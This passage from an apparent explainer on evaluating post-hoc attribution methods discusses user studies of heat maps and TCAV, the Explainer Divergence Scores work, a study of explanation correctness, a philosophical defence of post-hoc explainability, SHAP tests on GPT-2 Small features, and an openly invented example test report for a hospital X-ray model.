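| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led participants to reject the networks with shortcuts, though each lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, differences the researchers mark as statistically significant. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV gave a median rating below the midpoint. In this experiment, a heat map made people somewhat more doubtful but didn't expose the problem.

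People may have missed information that the maps contained. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) trained a classifier to tell from a heat map whether a network had a shortcut, using simple pictures of shapes, and tested it on maps from networks it hadn't seen. The classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square in the corner, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise, compared with 50% for guessing. For the stripe, it reached 90% even on clean images, if they came from the class with the shortcut.

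This doesn't solve the hospital's problem, because the classifier learned from maps of 140 networks labeled by whether they had that same shortcut. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no such examples. Cardozo and colleagues also found that maps of pure noise scored at least 0.965 on the similarity measures from the earlier study, close to the scores of ideal maps. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated a similarity near zero for random images, so the measure evidently depends on details such as how each team scaled the maps.

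### What people learn from a correct explanation

Testers usually assume that a more accurate explanation helps people understand a model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI. Participants saw line graphs and predicted whether the AI would label each one A or B. The label depended on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley, which was hard to tell apart from random movements elsewhere in the line. As the explanation, the researchers highlighted part of each graph, which overlapped the deciding stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants had 20 practice rounds with feedback, then 20 test rounds without it.

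| Overlap with the true stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants' accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold below which further errors make little difference. Another reason for the small drop between 70% and 55% is that participants were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

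Even with perfect highlighting (full overlap), only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. At 55% overlap, 37% said they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than chance.

A small gain on a benchmark may therefore make no difference to users, and a high score doesn't guarantee that they will understand the model. The study tested only one kind of error, a shifted highlight, and had no group without explanations. Its simulated AI always used the correct rule, so the results can't show how people react when an accurate explanation reveals a shortcut.

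### Attributions as fallible instruments

Some critics conclude from such results that scientists should avoid post-hoc explanations. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that these methods can produce scientific knowledge although they only approximate a model's behaviour. On one view in the philosophy of science, a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can trace all its steps. On another, an opaque model can teach us about the world if enough independent evidence connects the model to it. Oh concludes that scientists can use attributions to suggest hypotheses, as long as they acknowledge the approximation and test the hypotheses empirically.

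This defence is convincing when a separate check follows. In a search for genes that affect a drug response, a misleading attribution wastes a laboratory test, while a good one may lead to a discovery. The defence is much weaker for a doctor who acts on a heat map without checking it. Even in science, researchers need to know how often an explainer's suggestions are right, and whether a simple correlation would do as well. Faithfulness alone isn't enough, because a faithful explanation can give a high score to a suppressor variable that has no association with the disease.

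Oh limits the argument to supervised models built for scientific research and leaves out generative models, including large language models.

### From small networks to large language models

Some of the theory should carry over to large language models. A bigger network can represent more functions, so it meets Bilodeau and colleagues' richness condition more easily. The theorem assumes continuous inputs, while words are discrete, but the researchers expect a similar proof to work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. Rankings of explainers are much less likely to carry over, since they changed even between BERT and an LSTM.

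Recent work offers only indirect evidence. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on features inside GPT-2 Small rather than on the words of the input. GPT-2 Small is a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, about as many as the BERT model in the shortcut tests. They extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are off at any moment. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probe's predictions.

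To create known changes, they either deleted a sentence's only sentiment word or added a short clause with a sentiment word, such as "it was wonderful", to the end of a neutral sentence. They then checked whether SHAP scores could separate the internal features whose activity had changed from randomly chosen ones. The AUC was 0.52 for deleted words, which is close to guessing, and 0.79 for added ones.

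Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attributions detect a feature's presence more reliably than its absence. That would fit the image tests, in which explainers found watermarks more easily than missing watermarks. But the two edits also differ in position, since the added clause comes right before the last token, where the probe reads the features, while a deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence. The test also counts a feature as correct if its activity changed, whether or not the probe used it. A perfect explanation of the probe would give an unused feature zero attribution and could score lower as a result.

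In another experiment, they increased each feature's activity and measured how far GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved. For a probe with one hidden layer, SHAP and integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.62 with each other but only about 0.28 with these effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed warn that agreement between explainers isn't evidence that the explainers are right. That warning is sound, but the correlation with the effects may also be low because the scores explain the probe while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2, and the two may use the features differently.

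Checking whether an explainer finds the important words in a large model's input requires a different test. One could run the relabelling test on a fine-tuned copy of the model, with a planted word in place of the watermark. A pass would still apply only to that copy and that kind of task, and would give little evidence about whether the explainer can explain a long generated answer.

### A worked test report

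The numbers below are invented, but a real report for the hospital could take the same form. The tester gave X-rays random labels, added the same timestamp to every image labelled "cancer", and trained ten networks of the hospital's design on these images.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | When the timestamp has the largest effect of any patch, does SHAP rank it first? |
| Explained output and features | Cancer logit; 196 square patches, one of which contains the whole timestamp |
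| Removal rule | Paste in patches from the same positions in 10 training X-rays, five of them with the timestamp |
| Explainer settings | KernelSHAP with 2,000 and 10,000 masks, no penalty, fixed random seeds |
| Source of known reliance | Random labels that only the timestamp predicts |
| Proof of use | Each network labelled all 200 test images correctly; the probability of this by luck is below 10⁻⁶⁰ |
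| Size of the effect | In 10,000 mixed images per network, adding the timestamp raised the logit by at least 7; replacing everything else changed it by at most 1.5 |
| Score | Timestamp ranked first in 430 of 500 images (86%) with 2,000 masks and 495 of 500 (99%) with 10,000 |
| Chance level | 0.5% for a random patch; 31% for always choosing the patch with the most contrast |
| Untested conditions | Images without a timestamp, faint marks, interchangeable marks, cues spread over the whole image, networks trained on real labels, whether radiologists notice the result |

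If the limits measured on the sample hold for every mixed image in the calculation, the timestamp's effect is large enough to guarantee it the highest exact Shapley value. Half of the replacement X-rays have no timestamp, so its value is at least 3.5, while no other patch can exceed 1.5. Under that assumption, every miss is an estimation error, and the tester should reject the 2,000-mask setting but not Shapley values as a target.

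When SHAP uses 10,000 masks, the hospital has good reason to expect it to find a single strong mark in networks like these. If SHAP then finds nothing suspicious in the hospital's own network, that is some evidence against a shortcut of this kind on the images examined. It is not evidence against a faint mark, or against a difference between the hospitals' scanners that affects the whole image.
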